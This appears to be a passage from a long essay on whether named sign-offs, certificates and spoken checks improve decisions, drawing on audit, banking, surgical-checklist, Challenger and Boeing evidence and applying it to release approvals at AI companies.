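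As the customer, NASA had a right to question Thiokol. AI executives may accept questions from METR, which works with their companies' consent, but they may see a campaign group as an opponent if it accuses them of breaking the law. Its criticism could then make them defend a release more stubbornly, even when the criticism is correct.

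## Mandatory signatures and spoken checks in auditing, finance and surgery

Auditors and bank managers can lose their careers over a decision, and a surgeon's patient can die, whereas students in a laboratory don't face such stakes. All three professions have adopted rules about who must sign or speak up. Each rule began on a known date, so researchers can compare results before and after it.

### Separating a rule from everything else that changed

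A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a new rule is rarely the only thing that changes. The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the group under the rule with the change over the same period in a similar group outside it. Suppose serious errors fall from 10% to 7% of audits where partners start signing, and from 10% to 8% where they don't. The estimated effect of signing is

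(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1 percentage point

and the other two points of improvement would have happened anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but nobody can check it for the years that matter.

### Audit partners who sign their own names

When an accounting firm audits a listed company, one of the firm's partners, called the engagement partner, leads the work. In many countries the published audit report used to carry only the firm's name. A rule that adds the partner's name is a nearly ideal test of named sign-off, because it changes nothing else about the audit, the report or who is in charge.

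Audit quality is harder to measure because outsiders can't see how carefully an auditor worked. Researchers look instead for signs in the accounts that the auditor accepted questionable figures. A common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, and they are abnormal when a statistical model of the business can't explain them.

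Britain made partners sign audit reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the rule, and with companies in the United States and other European countries. In a test with 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals fell by 4.1% of a company's assets relative to the comparison companies. Companies also became less likely to just meet an earnings target, according to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. Just meeting a target can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach it. Audit fees also rose.

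Dutch audit partners started signing at least two years before British ones. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared several measures of audit quality in the Netherlands before and after the change, and with Britain, and detected no substantial improvement.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States, suggested in 2009 that partners sign audit reports in their own names. The large accounting firms objected, and after six years the board settled on a compromise. Partners still sign only the firm's name on the audit report, but the firm names the partner on a separate form, which it files with the PCAOB up to 35 days later. The rule applies to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017.

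Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) began *What's in a Name?* with a simple before-and-after comparison of 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of a misstatement fell after the rule, while fees rose. Another team had found similar results in 2018 and taken them as support for the rule.

Cunningham and colleagues then added three comparison groups. The first was large American companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholder meeting and posted the recording online, so the rule revealed nothing new about them. The second was American companies that had received their audit reports in the months just before the rule began. The third was British companies, whose partners had been signing for years. Compared with the two American groups, the rule had no significant effect on eight of the nine measures of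 quality. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the first group, but not significantly compared with either of the others.

| Country | What the rule added | Comparison companies | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Partner's signature on the report | American and other European | Better |
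| Netherlands | Partner's signature on the report | British | No substantial change |
| United States | Partner's name on a separate form | American companies with partners already named, or audited just before the rule; British | No significant change on eight of nine measures |

The American data don't rule out a small benefit. When Cunningham and colleagues used companies whose partners were already named as the comparison, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British estimate. Chan Li worked on both studies and used much the same design, so the difference between the two countries' results is less likely to be due only to researchers' choices.

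One of the American measures comes closest to measuring discrimination. It records whether the auditor's opinion on a company's financial controls matched a statistical model's prediction, so it counts false alarms as well as missed weaknesses. Mismatches increased in the simple comparison, but the rule had no significant effect on them once the comparison groups were included. This is weak evidence because the model also makes mistakes, but most of the other measures can't distinguish a more accurate auditor from a more cautious one.

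### Why a partner's name might add so little

American audit partners already had much to lose before their names became public. The PCAOB could sanction them personally, investors could sue, and their firms checked their work because the firm's name was on the report and it would have to pay. In the earlier incentive model, if publishing the name raises a sole signer's possible loss from 500 to 520, the highest risk the signer accepts falls only from 1% to 0.96%. Britain does not allow class action lawsuits, so British partners may have had more room to improve their care.

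The American rule was also a weak substitute for a signature. The PCAOB had originally argued that signing has psychological effects, and a form filed weeks later can hardly have the same effects. The accounting firms worried much less about legal liability from the form than from naming the partner in the report. KPMG told the board that it did not expect the form to make partners feel more accountable.

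Neither explanation accounts for the Dutch result, since Dutch partners signed the report and did not work under American liability law. The British estimate may be too high. Britain's rule came in during the financial crisis, and if British auditors reacted to the crisis more strongly than auditors elsewhere, the difference-in-differences estimate would include that reaction in the effect of the signature. The Dutch study's measures may also have missed an improvement.

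Naming one partner may also weaken other checks. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, argues that partners have less reason to monitor a colleague's audit when a failure hurts only that colleague's reputation. The paper suggests higher fees as one remedy, because more revenue gives both the named partner and the monitoring partner something to protect. That would fit the better audits and higher fees seen in Britain. Deng, Kim and Ye model a different side effect in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*. Publishing names shows other employers which partners are talented, so a firm may assign partners to less suitable clients to make the talented ones harder to spot.

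Higher fees could mean that partners examine the accounts more closely, or that they collect documents to protect themselves. A 2015 model by Joseph Carcello and another colleague predicts that named partners will gather more evidence and report more conservatively than is best for everyone. A Dutch rule that let firms take back partners' pay seems to have had a similar effect. The dissertation *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024) found that partners responded mainly by reducing the risk to their own pay, and it found little evidence that audits improved.

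### Chief executives' certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley

When the PCAOB proposed partner signatures, it compared them to the certificates that American chief executives and chief financial officers have had to sign since 2002. Congress introduced the certificates in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. For each annual and quarterly report, both officers certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statements, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

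The act is much harder to evaluate than the audit rules because it applied to nearly all listed companies at once. It also created the PCAOB, restricted the non-audit services auditors could sell to their clients, and required tests of internal controls. Any improvement after 2002 could be due to these changes or to executives' fear after Enron.

In June 2002, before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top executives of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by mid-August. If investors found the oaths informative, share prices should have moved when executives swore them. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no such reaction. Beverly Hirtle, who studied only bank holding companies, found that shares in the 42 she examined rose by 0.3% to 0.6%. Outsiders find banks'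 accounts unusually hard to check, so a personal oath may have mattered more to bank investors. Both studies measured what investors believed, and an oath can reassure investors without making the accounts any better.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied company accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. They found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to reach their targets by changing the business, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that include sales from a wasteful discount. People who have to sign for one kind of decision may shift the problem to another kind that they don't have to sign for. Similarly, an AI company whose executives approve only public releases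 could take more risk with models that only its staff use.

A chief executive can't check thousands of transactions in forty countries, so many companies added a chain of internal certificates below the two that the law requires. In this practice, called sub-certification, division heads and local finance managers sign statements about their own figures each quarter, often after collecting statements from people who report to them. At its best, this brings out information, because a manager who won't sign has to explain why, and the chief executive knows whom to ask.

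Sub-certificates can also protect the top executive more than they improve the accounts. An executive accused of certifying false figures can produce the signed assurances and argue that relying on them was reasonable. In the incentive model, that lowers b, the chance that blame reaches the signer, for the person Congress most wanted to hold responsible. NASA's chain of certificates before Challenger had a similar weakness. Companies chose whether to use sub-certificates, so comparing those that did with those that didn't would partly measure how careful the companies already were.

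### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain went further in specifying who answers for what. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. It has two main layers:

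- **Senior managers**, such as chief executives and heads of risk, need a regulator's approval before they start work. Each has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out which parts of the business that person answers for.
- **Certified staff** hold less senior jobs in which they could still do significant harm. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the work.

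These documents state in advance who will have to explain a failure. None of them records approval of a particular decision, so they are not named sign-offs in the strict sense. The regulator approves the person, whereas NASA's certificates and Anthropic's Risk Reports involve approval of a flight or an assessment. No outside body approves the choice of an AI company's chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer.

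Parliament at first intended to make senior managers prove they had acted properly if something went wrong in their area, but dropped this reversal of the burden of proof before it took effect. Under the duty of responsibility that replaced it, a regulator must show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. This is process accountability, close to the negligence rule in Shavell's analysis.

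The evidence that the regime works comes mostly from opinions. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. The other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025), also stated that the regime had driven up standards. But firms have a reason to give their own supervisor favourable answers, and there was no comparison group of similar British banks outside the regime.

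Fines on senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That fine was for his own conduct rather than for the business he oversaw. A case at the bank TSB is closer to a launch decision. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not use their accounts. The PRA later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that a key supplier was ready. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

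So few cases could mean that managers became careful, or that they rarely need to fear a fine. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) contains one sign that the regime does worry people. Several firms reported that candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, were reluctant to take senior jobs in Britain because of personal accountability. That may keep out people who don't want their work examined, but it may also keep out good managers who have safer offers elsewhere.

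#### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. HM Treasury received 58 responses. Large firms described thousands of individual assessments every year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality that added little to the firm's existing records. Firms also complained about having to update statements of responsibilities when somebody covered for a colleague or changed reporting lines. Other respondents wanted to keep the statements in law because they show who is responsible for what.

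Most respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, which would save money if the change went through, so their view of the certificates is not neutral. Still, annual renewal looks like a signature given without thought, because a manager signs for the same people each year and almost never has a reason to refuse.

The first changes did not need legislation, and most took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, though firms would still have to check that these staff were suitable (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). For some senior jobs, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that this could let unsuitable people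 into those jobs. The FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a current cost of roughly £434 million. It also acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

Britain would keep the senior managers' personal duty, which makes a few people explain their decisions, and drop much of the routine signing below them. The legislation for the second set of changes was in the House of Commons in late November 2026, as UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) records. The FCA hopes to put the new rules into effect in the second half of 2027. If the regulators ended certification in some firms a year before others, researchers could compare misconduct with and without the certificates.

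### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgical teams use a spoken check that resembles a launch poll in some ways. They work through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist in three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and confirm aloud who the patient is and what operation they are about to perform. The surgeon describes the expected blood loss, and somebody asks whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour.

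In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) report testing a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist.

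| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Chance could easily explain the small fall in deaths in Ontario. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A modest benefit is possible, but deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half, which is far outside that range. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without a checklist.

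Some of the gap is due to the hospitals' different starting points. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries. The smaller drop, taken on its own, could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals already did more of what the checklist asks for, so they had less to correct.

The other likely reason is how teams used it. In the eight hospitals, local staff introduced the checklist with training, and observers recorded six basic safety steps. Teams carried out all six in 34% of operations beforehand and 57% afterward, so the checklist changed what people did. In Ontario, the provincial government required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported very high use, but nobody in Urbach's study watched the operations. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon and safety researcher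 Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams were not really using it.

Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the check before incision for all of them, but no team carried out every item. A rule can make people tick the boxes without asking the questions, and only someone in the room can tell whether they asked them.

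In Utrecht, Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) examined more than 25,000 operations and compared those with complete and incomplete checklists. Patients whose teams completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying of patients treated before it was introduced. The odds did not improve for patients whose teams completed only part of it. This supports Leape, but less strongly than it appears to, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

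A trial in two Norwegian hospitals avoids much of that problem. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the fall in deaths. A larger, non-randomised comparison in South Carolina looked at fourteen hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. That is a relative improvement of 0.75 percentage points, although hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may have been improving in other ways.

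These studies support spoken checks more strongly than the audit studies support signatures. The benefit probably comes mostly from reminding people of steps they might forget and giving a nurse an accepted moment to mention a problem, and has little to do with blame. The checklist's questions also have definite answers, so "Has the patient had antibiotics?" is harder to answer carelessly than a request for "go" or "no go".

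### Rare disasters and companies without an inspector

Surgeons operate often enough for researchers to measure a change in the death rate, but shuttle flights were too rare for that. NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle flights, or 1.5%, the same as the death rate in the eight hospitals before the checklist. If a new sign-off rule halved that risk, researchers would need about 3,100 flights before the rule and 3,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of significance. At the shuttle's average of 4.5 flights a year, each set of flights would take nearly 700 years.

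The signers would learn just as slowly. A surgical team usually finds out within a month how a patient did. In the data Cunningham and colleagues used, companies corrected a misstatement on average 786 days after the start of the period it affected, which is slow but still within an audit partner's career. A launch director or an AI executive may get no such feedback for years. For rare disasters, the useful measure is therefore whether the signers did the work that their signatures stand for. The Texas operations suggest that an organisation's own records are a poor guide to whether they did.

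The PCAOB can inspect audit files and find poor work even when the audited company never collapses. No outside body routinely inspects AI companies' release approvals. METR and other outside reviewers see only what the companies agree to show them. The new AI laws mostly hold the company responsible rather than the person who approved the release.

A signature gives someone a reason to be careful only if others might discover carelessness, and without inspection they would probably discover it only after a disaster. I think signatures could therefore be more valuable at AI companies than at American accounting firms, but only if someone inspects the releases. If naming partners achieved little because inspectors, courts and colleagues were already watching them, it should achieve more where fewer people are watching. Adding a name to a release that nobody examines could repeat Ontario's experience,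 with excellent compliance figures and little change in what people do.

AI companies could adopt the more promising features of these rules with fairly little effort. They could require the approver to answer specific questions aloud before a release, such as which test result worries the evaluators most and what would make the company withdraw the model. An outside observer could attend a random sample of these meetings to check that the discussion took place, but would not learn whether the approver can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

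Some airport X-ray machines test that second ability by occasionally adding a false image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag. Supervisors can then learn how often screeners miss weapons, even though real ones are rare. An outside evaluator could also occasionally give approvers a realistic safety report with a serious flaw planted in it, then reveal the flaw before anyone acted on their decision. A few dozen of these, mixed with sound reports, would give approvers feedback that real releases can't, and would measure how often they refuse needlessly as well as how often they miss dangers. Executives would have less time for this than screeners do, and they might become suspicious of every report, but their staff could take the same test and the executives could see the results.

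## What happened afterward to the people who signed

Joseph Kilminster's name was the only one on the telefax in which Thiokol reversed its advice the night before Challenger launched, but he doesn't seem to have fared worse than the managers who made the decision with him. Thiokol took him off the booster programs and gave Robert Lund a different job, and Jerald Mason retired. Prosecutors charged nobody at Thiokol or NASA over the accident.

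### Careers at Thiokol and Marshall

| Person | Part in the decision | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol | Signed the recommendation to launch | Lost the booster programs |
| Jerald Mason, Thiokol | Led the discussion that reversed the advice | Retired |
| Robert Lund, Thiokol | Withdrew his recommendation against launching | Moved to another job |
| Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall | Challenged the engineers' evidence | Retired |
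| George Hardy, Marshall | Called the first recommendation appalling | Retired |
| William Lucas, Marshall | Saw the signed telefax and told nobody above him | Retired |
| Allan McDonald, Thiokol | Refused to sign | Sidelined, then put in charge of the redesign |
| Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol | Argued against launching | Sidelined, then left on sick leave |

Mulloy announced his retirement on 16 July 1986, and NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics* (2023) lists him as the third Marshall manager to leave since the accident, after Lucas and Hardy. None of the three had signed the telefax, but they had authority over the boosters, and the commission had publicly criticised their center. The Los Angeles Times' *Embattled Director of NASA Rocket Center to Step Down* (1986) reports that James Scheuer, a congressman from New York, called Lucas's departure entirely appropriate because the person at the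 top should offer to resign after a serious failure. That standard holds leaders accountable for their office whether or not they signed the decision.

A retirement does not necessarily mean that someone was blamed, though. Lucas was 64, and Mulloy had worked for the government for more than 30 years. Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy Space Center, announced his retirement six days before Mulloy did, although he had not known of Thiokol's objections.

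Some of the punishment was informal. Lund told Texas Public Radio (2016) that his neighbors had shamed him so much that his family had to move. His name was not on the telefax, but the hearings had made his part in the decision public.

The engineers who had rightly opposed the launch suffered too. Robert Ebeling, who raised the first alarm, felt guilty for 30 years. Brian Russell, then a 31-year-old program manager, told The Public's Radio that he most regretted staying silent when Thiokol came back on the line and gave NASA its new recommendation, because the people listening never heard that anyone disagreed. Russell has been telling this story to NASA's managers since April 2025.

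### The men who had objected

In early May 1986, McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs where they no longer dealt with NASA. More than 30 Democratic senators protested, and NASA's inspector general began an investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that Edwin Garrison, who ran the company's aerospace group, denied any intention to punish them. But the chairman, Charles Locke, had just told the Wall Street Journal that he paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people."

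Locke apologised for that remark before a House committee in June. He explained that McDonald had spoken harshly about NASA and that the company had wanted to avoid friction with its customer. The explanation is believable but not very reassuring, because the same wish may have contributed to the launch recommendation.

Thiokol depended on NASA's business, so it relented when Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened to bar it from future NASA contracts. According to Michigan Public (2021), the company promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. He retired in 2001 after 42 years there. But Boisjoly, in *Post-Disaster Treatment*, described the restoration as superficial, saying that McDonald got his old job back without a promotion while some people who had kept quiet were promoted. Both accounts may be partly right. McDonald's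 title was still "director" when he testified in June 1986, so the vice presidency must have come later.

Boisjoly's written record greatly helped the investigators but badly damaged his career, and he never really recovered his position. He had given the commission a packet of his memos, including a July 1985 warning that the joint could cause a catastrophe. By his account, Garrison rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry and had already ordered colleagues to keep him away from NASA. He went on sick leave on 21 July 1986 and never returned, and from January 1987 he lived on disability payments of 60% of his salary. He was suing Thiokol and had reason to describe its conduct at its worst, but the company confirmed in its own explanation that it had moved him.

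McDonald and Boisjoly did almost the same thing, but McDonald finished as a vice president and Boisjoly lost his career. Thiokol's approval procedures protected neither man. McDonald's rescue depended on a presidential commission, a famous accident and a contractor that could not risk angering Congress, and few employees who refuse to sign something can count on such circumstances.

### Thiokol's $10 million

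In February 1987, NASA and Thiokol agreed that the company would "voluntarily" give up $10 million of its fee. In return, NASA would not formally conclude that Thiokol was responsible for the accident. According to GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), NASA officials told Congress's auditors that they had believed throughout the negotiations that Thiokol was to blame.

NASA had considered making Thiokol replace the lost hardware, which Boisjoly valued at more than $2 billion. The reduction was about 0.5% of that. The maximum fee under the revised contract even rose slightly, from $84.4 million to $86 million, because Thiokol had more work to do:

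$47.8 million for work before the accident − $10 million + $48.2 million for completing the contract = $86 million

Thiokol lost more than the announced $10 million reduction. It also did an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee. At the rate of about 6.2% that NASA paid on other work soon after the accident, that work would have earned Thiokol about $31 million, so the missing fee probably cost it more than the reduction did.

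The signed telefax did not settle who was liable, because NASA had helped produce it. Marshall's chief counsel expected Thiokol to argue in court that NASA had used economic pressure to get the recommendation, since NASA and Thiokol were negotiating another production contract at the time. Thiokol could also have pointed out that NASA had accepted the joint's design.

The Public's Radio reports that Thiokol's contract also carried a $10 million penalty for a launch delay caused by the boosters. But GAO mentions a $10 million reduction only for a failed mission, so the broadcaster may have mistaken that for a delay penalty. If the contract did include both, a delay and the loss of a shuttle carried the same penalty. In the earlier incentive model, a company that considered only these penalties would then approve any launch that was not certain to fail.

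### What the courts made of the telefax

The families of four crew members settled for more than $750,000 each without going to court. Thiokol paid 60%, and neither it nor the government admitted liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*.

The family of a fifth crew member, Ronald McNair, sued Thiokol. In the Los Angeles Times' *Astronaut McNair's Family Sues Maker of Challenger Boosters*, their lawyer blamed four vice presidents for overriding the engineers, without singling out the one who had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the company settled in May 1987 on secret terms and that the court sealed the records.

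Jane Smith, whose husband Michael was Challenger's pilot, sued Mulloy personally for negligence. An appeals court ruled against her in 1989 because her husband had been a Navy officer killed in the course of his duties, which barred claims against the government and its employees (*Smith v. United States*, Roney, 1989). A 1988 federal law would probably have protected Mulloy anyway, because it directs most negligence claims over federal employees' work to the government. Public officials who approve a launch therefore face little risk of paying damages, however clear the record is.

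Boisjoly's lawsuits produced the only close legal examination of Kilminster's signature. He argued that Thiokol had defrauded the government by falsely certifying that the launch was safe. Winder (1988), in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.*, rejected this because the telefax gave an engineering judgment and a recommendation, which could be neither true nor false. The judge also dismissed Boisjoly's claims over his treatment at work, writing that although threatening an employee's job and damaging his reputation was not desirable, it was not outrageous enough to break Utah law.

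That ruling matters for how a company words a certificate. "We recommend launching" is very hard to prove false, but "No engineer in the meeting objected" is a statement of fact, and a manager who knew that one had would have thought hard before signing it. A certificate of specific facts gives the signer more to check and more to answer for than one that records an opinion. Likewise, an AI executive would have more to check and answer for when signing that every planned test was finished and that no evaluator asked for a delay than when signing that the risks are acceptable.

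### A test pilot at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, had dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over pilot training. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements because it understood that the software operated only in rare high-speed conditions. In November 2016 Forkner learned in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not then correct the FAA's understanding.

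Boeing settled with the Justice Department in January 2021 and paid about $2.5 billion. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines. The department stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. That October, a grand jury indicted Forkner for fraud. He was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the software change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025, after a further settlement.

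Forkner had left messages that a prosecutor could read to a jury, though he had not designed MCAS, chosen to let it rely on a single sensor or kept the MAX flying after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had far more authority but had left much less in writing. Boeing dismissed him in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting it.

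At Thiokol and Marshall, people with more authority generally suffered more damage to their careers. At Boeing, the criminal charge depended on written records. The difference makes sense because an employer can remove a manager for having been in charge, while a prosecutor has to prove what one person knew and intended. Forkner's acquittal shows that prosecutors had not proved fraud, not that he behaved well.

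### When the nearest person takes the blame

Forkner's lawyers were describing what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares certain workers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. These workers have limited control over a technological system but absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators for misunderstanding a stuck valve, although the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

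In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which few people can do well.

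Kilminster had heard the engineers' case and had the authority to refuse, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. A safety officer at an AI company could be in one if he or she has to sign for test results without the time, access or power to challenge them. The signature would then protect the people who chose the release date.

### Whether punishing people changes the organisation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks that even well-aimed punishment leaves most of the problem unsolved. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that Marshall's managers mostly followed the rules, rather than deliberately breaking them to keep to a schedule. After each flight that returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers found reasons to treat a little more damage as acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. If the organisation's routines and pressures led reasonable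 people to that decision, their replacements will face the same ones. Firing a few managers can make things worse by letting everyone else believe that the problem is gone.

The Columbia accident supports her argument. By 2003, Mulloy, Hardy and Lucas had left NASA more than sixteen years earlier, and its managers had come to treat foam hitting the shuttle as routine, much as their predecessors had treated O-ring damage. The board that investigated the accident concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers could not solve NASA's problems by themselves. But after Challenger NASA had also introduced new certificates, a separate safety office and recorded meetings, and these did not prevent the accident either. Columbia is therefore also evidence against relying on reorganisation alone.

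There are still good reasons to blame individuals. The managers Vaughan studied had choices, and Stanley Reinartz could have telephoned Arnold Aldrich about the O-rings under the existing rules. A manager who expects to answer for such an omission has a reason to make the call. Blame also matters to victims' families. When the first four families settled, the McNairs' lawyer was glad that somebody involved had finally acknowledged responsibility. An explanation based entirely on culture also suits executives who want to use a committee to avoid blame. Boisjoly complained in *Accountability* that there had been "zero accountability" because everybody involved had been able to transfer or retire without a penalty.

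The threat of blame may not deter a signer much when disasters are rare and the signer sincerely doesn't expect one. The managers at Thiokol believed the boosters would hold. A heavier penalty would have changed their decision only by making them less sure or more afraid of being wrong.

### Just culture and fear of reporting

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have tried to keep the benefits of blame without frightening people into silence. Their approach, known as "just culture", makes the response depend on what the person did, not on how much harm followed. In a common version:

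- Someone who makes an honest mistake gets support, and the organisation looks for what made the mistake easy.
- Someone who drifts into a risky shortcut without recognising the danger gets coaching.
- Someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk faces discipline.

The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether an equally competent colleague in the same situation would have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual makes little sense. Kilminster might pass this test, since three other experienced managers agreed with him. But all four men were under the same pressure from their customer, so the test could excuse a whole group that had gradually lowered its standards, which is what Vaughan described.

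The evidence that fear suppresses reporting is fairly good but imperfect. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates of medication errors in the better-led ones, although she had expected well-run teams to make fewer errors. Nurses in those units were apparently more willing to discuss mistakes. The sample was small, and she did not assign leaders at random. A larger effect appeared in Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980, but the same law made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from removing fear.

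This distinction matters more for a named sign-off than for most rules, because the approver's name is already on the document when something goes wrong. If the company punishes only those who ignored a warning or skipped a check, an approver's safest course is to ask for bad news. The company also has to protect the people who report it. California's SB 53 does some of this for AI by forbidding retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger and requiring large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, neither of which Boisjoly had.

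### Who could be liable for an AI release

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union penalize companies, not the executive who approved the release. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In most American states, a corporate officer who personally takes part in a wrongful act can still be held liable for it under ordinary law, but a senior title alone is not enough. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence that the executive took part in the decision. A signature on the release would supply that evidence, so lawyers may prefer a phrase like "OpenAI leadership" to a name.

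Families have begun to sue individuals as well as AI companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, after the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their son's suicide. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a Google event. In December 2025, another family alleged that Altman had personally overridden safety objections to the same model. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. These claims are against whoever had authority over the launch date, and a dated record of who approved what, and on what evidence, could help either side.

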